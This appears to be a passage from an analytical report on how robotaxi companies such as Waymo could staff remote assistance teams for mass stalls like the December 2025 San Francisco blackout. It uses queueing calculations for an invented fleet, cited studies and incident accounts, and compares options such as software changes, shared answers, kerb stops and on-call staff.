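| Minutes into the blackout | Cars driving | Cars standing | Wait for a car that asks at that moment |
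|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 616 | 184 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 484 | 316 | 30 minutes |
| 15 | 389 | 411 | 40 minutes |
| 30 | 238 | 562 | 55 minutes |
| 60 | 162 | 638 | 62 minutes |

Before the first minute is over, a new request in the hypothetical fleet already faces a wait of more than two minutes, which is long enough to count as a stoppage event. Half the fleet is stopped after about 14 minutes, so a manager who checked the request count every 15 minutes could find that many cars stopped at the first check.

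The queue also continues after the blackout ends. If the power returns after an hour, the 623 cars then waiting still need their 90-second answers, and every car that drives off goes back to asking for help once an hour. The assistants need about 62 minutes to clear the old requests. By then some 340 ordinary requests are waiting, and those take another 36 minutes. A one-hour blackout would therefore disrupt the service for about two hours and 40 minutes. The disruption would be much shorter if cars could drive on unaided once the signals at their junction came back, as should be possible for cars waiting for a confirmation check at a dark signal.

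These figures rest on several large simplifications. All 800 cars enter the blackout at the same moment, whereas a real outage may spread over hours and leave part of the city lit. No car solves its own problem while it waits, the company neither pauses the service nor calls in more staff, and the assistants work as fast in the second hour as in the first. All of these except the last make the result too pessimistic. Estimates for San Francisco ranged from 12 to 177 Waymo cars stopped at a typical moment, far fewer than the 650 here, so this hypothetical blackout is probably harsher than that evening was.

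### How much worse than normal is too much?

A planner won't know T and S for an emergency in advance, but can calculate the result for a range of values. The table shows these results for the invented fleet, with 800 cars and 15 assistants throughout.

| Time between requests | Handling time | Saturation point | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 45 seconds | 1,215 | 790 | almost none | 1 second |
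| 30 minutes | 45 seconds | 615 | 600 | 185 | 9 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 90 seconds | 615 | 600 | 185 | 19 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 90 seconds | 315 | 300 | 485 | 49 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 90 seconds | 165 | 150 | 635 | 64 minutes |

The number of waiting cars depends only on the ratio of T to S. Doubling the requests leaves 185 cars waiting, and so does doubling the handling time. But when handling time doubles, the queue moves half as fast, so each car waits twice as long as it would if requests had doubled. Slow answers deserve as much attention as extra requests, and they are easier to miss because the request count looks normal.

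The invented team fails once its work rises by a little over half. On an ordinary day that margin looked generous.

The same formula can also give the request rate at which a real team would saturate. Waymo has about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. If all of them were driving, the team would saturate when the average car asked for help more often than once every 42 handling times. That is one request every 21 minutes with 30-second answers, or about one every hour with 90-second answers. Waymo keeps its actual request rate secret.

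Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, a team is overloaded only if cars need help more than a third of the time. In the hypothetical blackout, each assistant can handle up to 11 cars, so a fleet with one assistant for every three cars would avoid a queue. However, it would need 267 assistants for 800 cars, about 18 times as many as the hypothetical fleet has.

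### Many requests at the same moment

The blackout calculation spreads the requests out because cars reach dark junctions at different times. When a lost link returns, or one fault hits every car, the requests may arrive at once. Division gives the time to clear a single batch, as it did for the 200 cars released after an outage. Choosing the number of staff in advance is harder when batches of varying size keep arriving at unpredictable times.

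Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) worked on that problem for driverless cars in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, but each of their batches comes from a single car. They studied "look-ahead assistance", in which a car that expects trouble sends its situation to the remote centre early. Computers there simulate many ways the scene might develop, and a different person says what the car should do in each, so the car has the answers before it reaches the difficulty. One request thus creates a batch of perhaps hundreds of short tasks. Bigger batches make the car safer because they cover more possible futures and let several people check the same one. Hickert and colleagues instead have one person drive the car through the whole manoeuvre.

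The number of tasks in such a system jumps when a batch arrives, then falls as the assistants work through it. While there are more tasks than assistants, everyone is working and the number falls at a steady rate. Once there are fewer tasks than assistants, some assistants are idle, and the fall slows as fewer tasks remain. Daw and colleagues prove that, for large batches, the number of tasks can be modelled like the water level in a reservoir (a "storage process"). They use this model to find how many assistants are needed to keep the chance that all of them are busy below a chosen target. The invented fleet's queue drains in the same two phases, and the first is fast only if there are enough assistants.

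Why wouldn't an ordinary staffing rule do? The usual one for large teams is to hire enough people for the offered load A and add a margin proportional to its square root. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces the rule to a 1981 paper by Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt. The square root is there because independent requests bunch only by chance, and the number in progress then has a variance equal to A. If requests come in batches of n, the load can be the same, but from the expressions Daw and colleagues give, the variance becomes:

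variance = A × (n + 1) ÷ 2

When n = 1, the variance is A. In the invented fleet on an ordinary day, A is ten and the standard deviation is 3.2, so the five spare assistants cover about 1.6 standard deviations. If the same 800 requests an hour came in groups of ten cars, the average load would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 7.4, and the same protection would take about 22 assistants instead of 15. Daw and colleagues write that treating batches as a mere increase in the arrival rate "will always lead to inadequate staffing".

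Their example of a taxi fleet shows how large the gap can get. They took these figures from public data or assumed them:

- Each taxi drives 70,000 miles a year, with 63% of a day's miles in the evening shift, from New York's taxi statistics.
- A car needs help once every 5,205 miles, the rate at which Cruise's test cars disengaged in San Francisco in 2018.
- Each task takes one minute on average.
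- The system may be full no more than 0.1% of the time.
- Batches average 100, 250 or 500 tasks.

Larger fleets need more operators, but the number grows more slowly than the fleet. Once a fleet reaches 1,000 taxis, even batches of 500 need no more than one operator per taxi, and smaller batches need far fewer. Doubling the batch size exactly doubles the number of operators. If the evening shift lasts 12 hours, this method gives about 200, 500 and 1,000 operators for 1,000 taxis at the three batch sizes.

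In the largest of these cases, a fleet of 1,000 taxis would ask for help about twice an hour, so even with 500 tasks each time, the work would keep only 16 people busy on average. A planner who staffed for that load plus a square-root margin would hire about 30 people, but the method for batches gives about 1,000, who would be idle more than 98% of the time. Daw and colleagues conclude that remote help is already much more efficient than a safety driver in each car. That holds for their smaller batches and for bigger fleets, but with 1,000 taxis and batches of 500, remote help would take about as many people as safety drivers would.

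They also estimated peak-hour staffing needs for all the traffic in each of the ten largest American metropolitan areas. Los Angeles drivers cover slightly more than twice as many miles as Minneapolis drivers, but Los Angeles needs only 1.8 times as many staff for the same batch size. So the pooling advantage remains when batches arrive often and independently, but it disappears when the batch grows with the fleet, as it does if one fault stops every car.

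If all 800 cars in the invented fleet sent a 45-second request at once, its 15 assistants would need 40 minutes to answer them. In the larger version, with 8,000 cars, 115 assistants give about the same service on ordinary days, but they would need 52 minutes to answer a request from every car. To match the smaller fleet's 40 minutes, the larger one would need ten times as many assistants, or 150.

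Each car in a mass stall blocks a different piece of road, whereas all the tasks in one of Daw and colleagues' batches concern a single car. They say their results also apply to bursts from other causes, and that a quick enough burst may closely resemble a batch. They are more cautious about simple formulas like the one for variance, which they offer as a guide to intuition because it requires batches to arrive frequently. Blackouts are infrequent, so a planner should use the formula for the small clusters of an ordinary week and calculate a mass stall as a single event.

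*Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) simulates what happens when a planner sizes a fleet for independent requests and the requests coincide. It looks at drones on inspection missions, where a spare must take over when a working drone needs replacing. Erlang B can give a number of spares, but it assumes independent requests, and the drones tend to need replacing together. In one difficult scenario, 95% of the occasions when a fleet sized this way ran out of spares fell in the busiest tenth of five-minute windows, and in another, all of them did. An average over the whole mission would have made the shortage look small.

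### When the forecast is wrong

Requests can also run high for an hour or a day without any obvious batch. Erlang's formulas require a known average rate, but a planner only has a forecast. Call-centre planners often face this problem, since bad weather or a faulty bill can bring in more callers than chance would explain. They handle it by treating the rate itself as random.

If the forecast load is A and a typical forecast error is a fraction r of it, the number of requests in progress has a variance of about A + (r × A)². Chance bunching contributes the A, and the forecast error contributes the rest. For a small team the error hardly counts. Take an error of 10%:

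- With 800 cars and a load of 10, the standard deviation rises from 3.2 to 3.3.
- With 8,000 cars and a load of 100, it rises from 10 to 14.
- With 80,000 cars and a load of 1,000, it rises from 32 to 105.

The margin a big team needs therefore grows in proportion to its load, so a square-root margin becomes too thin. The invented team of 15 would fall behind for good only if requests ran 50% above forecast, which is five times the typical error. The 115 assistants of the 8,000-car fleet would fall behind at 15% above forecast. If errors follow a bell curve, that happens in about one hour in 15, even without a blackout or flood.

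This correction works for everyday misses, but it won't give the staffing needed for a rare emergency, because a rare emergency barely changes the average. Nine hours a year of the hypothetical blackout, with eight times the usual work, would raise the fleet's average load for the year from 10 to about 10.07.

Daw and colleagues review two models of random arrivals that separate the sources of a surge more clearly. In a Cox process, outside events push the request rate up and it then decays, as when a power cut hits a district and crews restore power. In a Hawkes process, each request raises the rate of further requests for a while, as when a robotaxi stops in a lane and traps another behind it. A fleet's request log could help a planner tell the two apart. Requests that jump across the city within minutes likely have an outside cause, while requests that spread along a street from one stopped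 car come from cars blocking each other.

### A whole city in lockdown

Goodall's lockdown estimate gives the size of a citywide surge, with 147,000 cars in Boston and 19,072 remote operators for the whole country. The staffing model comes from his earlier *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (2020). To estimate the average number of cars on the road, Goodall takes the 101 billion hours that Americans' vehicles run each year, according to a national travel survey, and divides by the 8,760 hours in a year.

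The comparison counts cars and people but leaves out time. If each car needed only the five minutes that Goodall allows for an ordinary request, the national workforce of 19,072 could help all of Boston's cars in 39 minutes, provided everyone was at a desk and had nothing else to do. But they work in shifts, and with a quarter of them on duty it would take over two and a half hours. If each car needed a remote driver for a 20-minute trip home, the same quarter would need more than ten hours. So Goodall is right that the workforce couldn't cover the city at once, but whether the result is a delay or a collapse depends on what each car needs.

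Goodall's scenario also differs from a blackout because somebody wants the cars to stop. He imagines a government keeping people at home by jamming wireless links, adding closures to digital maps or placing a few traffic cones, which automated cars will obey. An assistant could in principle guide a car past a cone, but Goodall points out that assistants or their employers might refuse, and that the authorities might block the connection. No number of staff would then be enough, and his figure of 147,000 is better read as the number of cars one official decision could strand.

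### What the formulas leave out

All these calculations treat the cars as separate, but on a street a car that has received the right answer may still be blocked by the car in front. Suppose that in the invented blackout half the answers go to blocked cars, which then have to rejoin the queue. The assistants are as busy as before but free only five cars a minute. The number of cars driving settles at 75, and each stop lasts an average of 145 minutes, more than double the earlier figure.

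The finite-source model accounts for the fact that stopped cars make no new requests, but it leaves out the new requests they cause among the cars still moving. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of telephone queues in the American food-aid programme SNAP, shows how badly a planner can go wrong by omitting this kind of feedback. The standard model for callers who hang up, Erlang-A, assumes they never call back, so each one shortens the queue. The study's own model lets congestion affect later demand, and Erlang-A recommended up to 84% fewer staff than that model did. The figure comes from one programme's call centres, and it measures Erlang-A's error only if the study's model is the better one. A robotaxi that gives up waiting and crosses by itself is much like a caller who hangs up, because it leaves the queue but may need help again at the next dark junction.

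In a fleet, this kind of feedback can lengthen the wait only so much. If jams cut the time between requests in the invented blackout from 15 minutes to seven and a half, the number of vehicles driving would fall from 150 to 75 and the wait would rise from 64 minutes to 71. The increase is small because most of the fleet has already stopped. Feedback does more damage early on, when it can push a team that was just coping past its saturation point.

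Handling time also changes under pressure, but the formulas hold it fixed. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested three ways for a remote operator to guide automated vehicles past road works, such as drawing a path or setting waypoints, with different numbers of requests open at once. Operators with four open requests left them unattended longest on average, and the times also varied most between operators. The assistants in the invented example take one request at a time, which avoids part of this problem. But if long queues and worse video increased their handling time from 90 seconds to two minutes, the wait would rise from 64 minutes to 90.

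Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Human in the Loop Automation*, do let service times depend on the state of the system. Their queueing model covers a ride service with fewer remote drivers than cars and separates three regimes, from "supply-limited" to "supply-rich", by how the supply of vehicles compares with the workload. The model is for remote driving, so a planner can't simply put a remote-assistance team's numbers into it, but the approach is right for a surge, when the time per request also changes.

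Remote help cannot free every car. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a review of incidents with stopped automated vehicles, finds that many needed first responders, either to reach remote help or to switch off the automated driving by hand. The finite-source model, however, releases every car after 90 seconds. If 2% of answers in the invented blackout failed for good, then at 600 answers an hour, 12 more cars an hour would have to be fetched, and each may have other cars stuck behind it.

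The queue length also doesn't show where the cars are. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman counts it as a safety problem if dozens or hundreds of robotaxis block roads while they wait for help, because they might hold up emergency crews during a disaster. In the calculation, a car waiting at the kerb and a car blocking the doors of a fire station each add one to the 635. Moving the car at the fire station to the front of the queue would leave the average wait at 64 minutes, but it might do more good than anything else an assistant did that evening.

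## Cutting the number of requests

In the invented blackout, each assistant can keep up with requests from 11 cars, so the fleet's 15 assistants can handle only 165 of its 800. A company that relied on hiring would need 73 assistants, nearly five times its present team, just to keep up with the whole fleet. About three in four requests would still queue, though for only about 20 seconds on average.

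The company could instead change the cars so that they ask for help less often. If each car in the hypothetical fleet asked every 150 minutes instead of every 15, the saturation point would be 15 × (150 ÷ 1.5 + 1), or 1,515 cars, with the same number of assistants. Almost every car that asked would get an assistant immediately.

A tenfold cut in requests is hard to achieve because ordinary requests continue during a blackout. In the hypothetical blackout, each car sends four requests an hour, three about dark signals and one about everyday obstacles such as cones and double-parked vans. New software for dark signals affects only the first three, so even eliminating them would cut requests only fourfold.

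| Change to the invented blackout | Requests per car per hour | Handling time | Saturation point | Assistants needed for 800 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 90 seconds | 165 | 73 |
| Nine in ten dark-signal requests removed | 1.3 | 90 seconds | 477 | 26 |
| All dark-signal requests removed | 1 | 90 seconds | 615 | 20 |
| Nine in ten dark-signal requests removed, normal handling time | 1.3 | 45 seconds | 938 | 13 |
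| Nine in ten of all requests removed | 0.4 | 90 seconds | 1,515 | 8 |

Removing nine in ten of the dark-signal requests would halve the wait, from 64 minutes to about 32, but the invented team would still be overloaded. Even removing all of them wouldn't be enough unless the time to handle each remaining request also fell from 90 seconds towards normal. It may not, because confirming a dark signal is probably one of the quicker jobs, and the requests that remain will be the harder ones. Better software should reduce the extra staff a blackout requires, but it may not remove the need for them.

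### Changing when a car asks

A car's software always has some uncertainty about what its sensors detect, so its designers set a confirmation threshold, the level of confidence required for the car to act without help. If the software has 99% confidence that a traffic signal is dead, the car will cross if the threshold is 98% but request help if the threshold is 99.5%.

The right threshold depends on how long an answer takes. Let p be the chance that a car makes a mistake if it relies on its own judgement, and q the chance that it makes one after asking. Let H be the harm a mistake does, w the time the car stands waiting, and c the harm done by each minute it stands there. Asking is worthwhile when:

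(p − q) × H > w × c

On an ordinary day in the invented fleet, w is about 46 seconds, so it makes sense to ask even if the check rarely prevents a mistake. In the invented blackout, w is about 65 minutes, some 85 times as long, and c also rises as traffic builds up behind the car. Nobody can put exact numbers on H and c, but a threshold that suits an ordinary day will produce far too many requests in a blackout.

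Waymo set its confirmation rule for dark signals during its early deployment, and wrote after the blackout that it was refining the rule to "match our current scale". The hypothetical team can keep up, while also handling ordinary requests from the other cars, until about 65 cars, or 8% of the fleet, are among dark signals. An outage of a few blocks would rarely affect that many cars.

Lowering the threshold for dark signals may add little risk. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars can confidently recognise dead signals "in most contexts". If so, many of the requests on 20 December concerned signals the software had already recognised as dead. A company could also let the threshold fall as the queue grows, but then its cars would take their biggest risks on the most chaotic streets. It would be safer to let a waiting car keep watching the junction and withdraw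 its request once its confidence is high enough.

### Telling every car about the blackout

A driver may think one dead traffic light is broken, but after five in a row knows the power is out. By the end of January 2026, Waymo had a system that gives its cars similar knowledge by marking a region as blacked out, which it says reduces their requests about dead signals.

Waymo hasn't described how its software uses the mark, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why it could help so much. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is dead on an ordinary day, and a working signal looks dead one time in 1,000 because of glare or a lorry in the way. A signal that looks dead then has only an even chance of being dead. In a marked region where nine signals in ten are dead, that chance rises to 99.99%, so the car can cross without asking for help, using the same cameras and the same confidence threshold.

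The mark has to be right, though. When the power comes back, a car still relying on the old mark may mistake a red light in glare for a dead signal and treat the junction as a four-way stop. Crews restore power district by district, so the company has to remove the mark the same way. The mark also doesn't show whether drivers on the cross street will give way, which may have been the harder problem at five o'clock on 20 December.

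The mark also has to arrive early. In the hypothetical blackout, half the fleet has stopped after about 14 minutes, so Waymo's new alert on rising requests matters. If staff mark the region after half an hour, 547 requests are already waiting, and the assistants need 55 minutes to answer them unless the cars can withdraw them. Cars that have lost their connection won't receive the mark.

Other causes need other kinds of context. Campbell reports that when heavy rain flooded San Francisco streets in November 2026, one Waymo stopped in a flooded crosswalk and another idled in the middle of a road with its rider inside. Marking the city as flooded wouldn't have given either car the depth of the water in front of it. The city's emergency management and fire departments have asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, which would keep cars away from fires and other incidents.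 At the March 2026 hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper told the supervisors he couldn't commit to this.

### One answer for several cars

A request at a dark junction can cover both whether the signal is dead and whether the way is clear. The signal's state is the same for every car there and may not change for hours, but whether the way is clear changes every few seconds. Waymo wrote in its filing that the check verifies that it is "safe and appropriate to proceed", which could cover both questions. Its spokesperson gave Smart Cities Dive (2025) a narrower description, saying that cars stood longer than usual "to confirm the state of the affected intersections".

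An assistant could assess a junction once, and the system could send the answer to every car waiting there and every car that arrives later. Suppose the signals are out at 200 junctions in the hypothetical blackout. At ten answers a minute, a team working only on this would cover all 200 in 20 minutes, however many cars were waiting. Under the ordinary method, each car waits 64 minutes and has to request help again at the next junction where the signals are out. Each car would still have to judge the traffic for itself before crossing.

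None of the companies has said that its assistants do this. Waymo says its assistants respond to specific requests from individual cars. The closest practice any operator reports is a regional mark, which in effect gives one answer for hundreds of junctions.

Sharing answers also means that an assistant who wrongly reports a dead signal misleads every car at the junction instead of just one. The company could require a second assistant to agree before the system passes an answer on. In the invented blackout, assistants would then give 400 answers, still fewer than the 635 requests that would otherwise be waiting.

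### Somewhere harmless to wait

Some requests will remain whatever the software does, so it matters where a car waits. On 20 December some Waymos stopped before the junction and others in the middle of it, according to Fortune. A car at the kerb can wait 40 minutes without doing much harm, and it doesn't trap other robotaxis, which would then send their own requests. A kerb stop lowers c in the formula above, so a company whose cars can reliably stop at the kerb can keep a more cautious threshold.

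Smith argues that regulators should care about the difference. Under SAE J3016, a Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe stop without human help, while a Level 3 vehicle may rely on someone to take over. Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that waits for advice by pausing in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. He has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the standard's definition of a "minimal risk condition".

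A car that is first in line at a junction, with traffic beside and behind it, usually can't reach the kerb, so it has to pull over earlier if it is going to wait there. The remote centre could estimate the wait from the length of its queue and send that estimate to every car. A car facing a wait of more than two minutes could then pull over one street before the dark signal. Waymo's cars can do at least part of this, since the company ordered them to pull over and park after it suspended service.

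Dense traffic makes all of this harder. The car needs a free space, a gap in the next lane to reach it, and later another gap to get out. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes Lurie's letter to the state about that year's Fourth of July fireworks. He wrote that Waymo cars were already struggling with the traffic and pedestrians before the show and ended up "immobilized in travel lanes", trapping the city's shuttle buses.

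Getting cars off the road doesn't always help either. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. At six metres each, the 635 waiting cars of the invented blackout would need almost four kilometres of free kerb. A planner can list waiting places and count how many cars each can hold, but a city centre probably won't have enough room for a whole fleet. Sending fewer cars into the dark area and cutting their requests both reduce the space needed.

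### What a removed check costs

When a company removes a check, it also removes a safeguard. The value of that safeguard depends on how often the remote assistant is right, and in an incident in Austin, Texas, the assistant made an error that the software had not.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident at about 7:55 AM on 12 January 2026, when a school bus had stopped to pick up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, and the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas, and the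 car behind followed it, but nobody crashed.

In the formula's terms, asking replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. The NTSB is still investigating the cause, and its account doesn't cover what the assistant could see, how long the answer took or whether other requests were waiting. The software accepted an answer that contradicted what had made it stop. A sensible change would be to make it require more evidence for "go" than for "stay", because a car that wrongly goes can hit a child, while wrongly staying causes a delay.

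The case doesn't show that cars would be safer at school buses without the check. Before Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by its cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Neither source gives the number of those passes that followed an assistant's answer. If most didn't, the software was making many mistakes on its own.

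The best evidence on how the software handles dark signals is the 7,000 crossings that Waymo counted on 20 December, which the company says its cars made without incident. When nothing goes wrong in n attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence), or one in 2,300 here. At that upper limit, the invented fleet would average nearly three bad crossings in a single blackout if each of its 800 cars crossed eight dark signals. Assistants had approved some of Waymo's crossings, so the record isn't a test of the software alone.

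The case for dropping the check is still stronger at dark signals than at school buses. Thousands of dark-signal requests can arrive together, and each car that waits for an answer may block a junction. Dropping the check there would also give assistants more time for other requests. Someone who has just confirmed 50 dead signals in a row may look less carefully at the next picture, which could show a school bus.

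### Results since December 2025

Waymo announced the blackout update three days after the outage, and Cooper told the supervisors in March that the whole fleet had it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) lists "adjustments to their automated driving system" among the steps Waymo described. But the company has published no figures showing whether its cars now request help less often at dark signals or wait less time for answers.

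The stalls of July and November 2026 don't test the update, because crowds and water caused them. They do show that many cars can still get stuck at once for reasons that a blackout mark can't address. Waymo replied to Lurie's letter that it had successfully supported other big events, such as the NBA All-Star Weekend and FIFA World Cup games. But organisers announce those events months ahead, and the traffic lights stay on.

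Waymo could measure the update's effect without waiting for another citywide blackout. Small outages are common enough that it could compare the number of requests per hundred dark signals before and after the update. It could also run the new software on recordings from 20 December and count how many of that evening's requests the software would still have sent.

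## Adding staff for a surge

During its blackout, the invented fleet of 800 cars would be 58 assistants short, or 11 short if nine in ten of its dark-signal requests were removed. The extra assistants must be trained before the blackout begins. According to the companies' letters to Markey, Motional's training takes about 60 days, and Waymo lets its agents answer a type of request only after they have passed a test on it. How much the extra assistants help depends mostly on how soon they can start.

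### Five minutes or forty-five

Suppose the invented company has 60 trained people at home and calls them when the blackout begins. If they log in after 45 minutes, about 180 of the 800 cars are still moving and 618 have stopped. The enlarged team of 75 can release 50 cars a minute instead of ten, but it needs another 47 minutes to clear the queue.

If the same 60 people log in after five minutes, the number of standing cars peaks at 184 as they start. The wait for a new request drops at once from 17 minutes to about two. The table gives results for other starting times, calculated with the same equations. The last column is the total time all cars spend standing in the first hour, including while an assistant is helping them.

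| When the 60 people start | Cars standing at that moment | Queue cleared | Car-hours standing in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 184 | 30 minutes into the blackout | 94 |
| After 15 minutes | 411 | 55 minutes | 183 |
| After 30 minutes | 562 | 75 minutes | 320 |
| After 45 minutes | 618 | 92 minutes | 435 |
| Never | – | Not while the blackout lasts | 490 |

In the first hour, the late arrivals save 55 car-hours and the early ones almost 400. Eight people starting after five minutes would save about as much in that hour as 60 people starting after 45 minutes. The 60 would help more in a long blackout because they would eventually clear the queue. With only eight extra people, the invented team could keep up with 253 cars.

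A company can also gain time by calling staff in earlier. On 20 December 2025, San Francisco's main power failure came almost four hours before Waymo's requests surged, and Waymo's own buildings had lost power by about 3 PM. If Waymo had called staff then, those who needed 45 minutes to reach a desk could have been there well before 5 PM. Waymo's new alert on dark-signal requests goes off only after cars have started sending them, so an alert tied to the power supply would be better. It would produce false alarms, but at the invented wage of $40 an hour, paying 60 people for four unnecessary hours would cost only $9,600.

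### Where the people could come from

None of the seven companies that wrote to Markey gave a call-out time, so the starting times in this table are judgements.

| Source | Time to start | Preparation | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare assistants on shift | Seconds | None | More than about 1.5 times the normal work, in the invented fleet |
| Trained staff at other desks | 5 to 10 minutes | A certificate for at least one type of request, and practice | A stall that keeps their own desk busy |
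| On-call staff at home | 30 to 60 minutes | Full certification and recent shifts | A disaster where they live, or a surge that peaks before they arrive |
| Teams in other cities | Seconds, if they share a queue | Knowledge of local roads | A national network failure or a faulty update to every car |
| A contractor or another operator | Minutes with the right tools and training, otherwise weeks | The same as for the company's own staff | An event that also hits its other clients |

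A company could recall assistants who are on a break. With breaks like May Mobility's, the invented fleet has about 18 assistants at work to keep 15 answering, so recalling the other three would add a fifth to the number answering for as long as they could go without rest. Shift changes offer more extra staff. Waymo's example shifts run from 5 AM to 2 PM, 1 PM to 10 PM and 9 PM to 6 AM, so they overlap for three hours a day. The company could ask the outgoing shift to stay, but if surges came at random hours, only one in eight would begin during an overlap.

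A mass stall also gives rider support more work, which makes it harder to borrow staff from that team. When a trip is interrupted, Waymo's support team contacts the rider, so every stopped car with someone inside can add a call. The line for police and firefighters was also under strain during the blackout. City staff called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the slow answers on the surge in requests from its cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

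Better candidates are people whose usual work can stop without harm. Waymo's assistants do some simple tasks, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, and some of these could wait. A company could also assign trained assistants to review recorded sessions, then move those assistants to the live queue when it fills up. Former vehicle operators are another source. Aurora has retrained some of its own as remote assistants, according to Interiano. Those who later moved to other jobs could keep their certificates if they still worked an occasional shift.

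On-call staff probably have to travel to work. Waymo's agents use only company devices and work in restricted rooms where they may not have their own phones, and Zoox forbids its staff to take sensitive information out of the operations centre. Working from home would avoid the journey but make it harder to control who sees live video from the street. On-call staff also have to be fit to work. May Mobility asks its assistants before every shift whether they are rested and sober, and on the last Saturday before Christmas a fair number might not have been. If half of those called can come, a company that wants 60 people has to keep 120 on its list.

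### A shared team can spread the stall

Pooling across cities is the fastest way to add people from elsewhere, but it adds fewer than it might seem. Suppose the invented fleet of 800 serves one of the ten cities covered by the 8,000-car version's 115 assistants. The other nine cities generate enough ordinary work to occupy 90 people. Leaving them 97, which keeps their average wait near two seconds, frees 18 for the city with the blackout, only three more than if it had its own team of 15. Ten separate teams would employ 150 people, so pooling has left the company with 35 fewer people to draw on during the blackout.

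If the company instead answers all requests in order of arrival, the wait in the city with the blackout settles at about 12 or 13 minutes in a long enough blackout, rather than 64. But every car that needs help in the other nine cities waits just as long, and about 1,300 cars end up stopped where the power is still on. A company that pools its staff needs to limit how many of them one city can take.

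Waymo's four centres already share the whole fleet's work. The company also says it can deploy more agents when needed, but it doesn't say where they come from.

A contractor could spread the cost of standby staff over several fleets, as long as a single blackout doesn't affect them all. Another robotaxi company's assistants would understand the job but not the software, and their employer would probably need them at the same time. At the March 2026 hearing, supervisors also asked about paying firms like DoorDash for ad hoc help with stalled cars. Those workers would presumably go to the cars, which would help with cars that can't move but wouldn't shorten the queue of requests for remote help.

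### What Waymo promised

At that hearing, Sam Cooper said Waymo had improved its staffing for significant incidents, but he had no figure for how many extra people it had hired, KQED reported. The company's representatives also declined to say when capacity would increase.

Waymo bases its ordinary staffing on request rates by city and time of day and on projected trips and mileage. That is a good way to prepare for a busy Friday, but the forecast is based on hours very different from a blackout. Jain described a system for adding assistants as demand rises. If it was already running on 20 December, it didn't add enough people in the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension of service. Waymo hasn't said whether it added any.

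For emergencies, Waymo has a team of incident managers on duty day and night and more than 100 specialists on call, according to its January filing. The filing describes them as coordinating the company's response and doesn't indicate that they answer requests from cars. They could still shorten the start-up time by spotting trouble early and calling in assistants sooner.

Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, said Waymo must be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". His colleague Myrna Melgar thought its support adequate for ordinary days but not for a disaster. In February, Waymo said it had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles. The fleet has since grown by half. A November recall covered all 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. With 70 agents on duty, each would now cover 64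 vehicles, up from about 43. Waymo would need about 105 on duty just to restore February's ratio.

### Assistants in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on them to judge conditions in San Francisco during an emergency, and Jain replied that their location hadn't mattered in the blackout. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects to the practice in general, because distance slows the link, foreign laws may protect data less well, and the agents abroad need only a local driving licence. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla used the blackout to argue that its own staff, all in the United States, are more reliable. Tesla competes with Waymo and offered no evidence that assistants in Arizona or Michigan cleared requests faster that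 evening.

Jain is probably right as far as the queue is concerned. The slower link abroad adds 0.2 seconds to an exchange. If every request in the hypothetical blackout took that much longer, the 64-minute wait would grow by 11 seconds. With ten exchanges per request, it would grow by less than two minutes.

The licence objection is harder to judge. An assistant who doesn't know the local rules may answer slowly or wrongly. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents on local road rules, but it publishes no error rates by site. The Austin school-bus case is poor evidence against assistants abroad because the assistant was in Michigan, though Markey's office suggests they might not have held an American licence.

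A distant centre has some advantages in a surge. An earthquake in California won't injure its staff or cut their power, and 3 AM in San Francisco in December is 7 PM in Manila, when people are much easier to call in. But agents abroad can't do the work of Waymo's Event Response Team. In a mass stall, more police officers and tow truck drivers need to talk to someone, and roughly half the agents on duty can't take their calls.

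### Rules that fix a ratio

Some regulators have tried to guarantee enough remote staff by limiting the number of vehicles per person. The best-known example, a 2023 guideline from China's transport ministry, reportedly calls for at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. Human Progress attributes the ratio to concern for traffic safety and fear for the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. The ratio serves the employment goal well because it creates a job for every three cars, whether or not the cars need help.

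A set ratio of assistants to cars can't guarantee a quick answer. The invented fleet has one assistant for every 53 cars both on an ordinary day and during the blackout, but the average wait rises from one second to 64 minutes. Even in a small fleet with one operator for every three cars, a ten-minute call to the police about one car may leave another waiting the whole time. When the network fails, the operator can't reach any of the three.

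A high ratio of cars to assistants doesn't mean slow answers either. If the invented fleet's cars asked for help once every ten hours instead of every hour, four assistants could cover all 800 cars, or 200 each, with an average wait of less than half a second. A strict limit on cars per assistant would make the company hire people it no longer needed because its software had improved.

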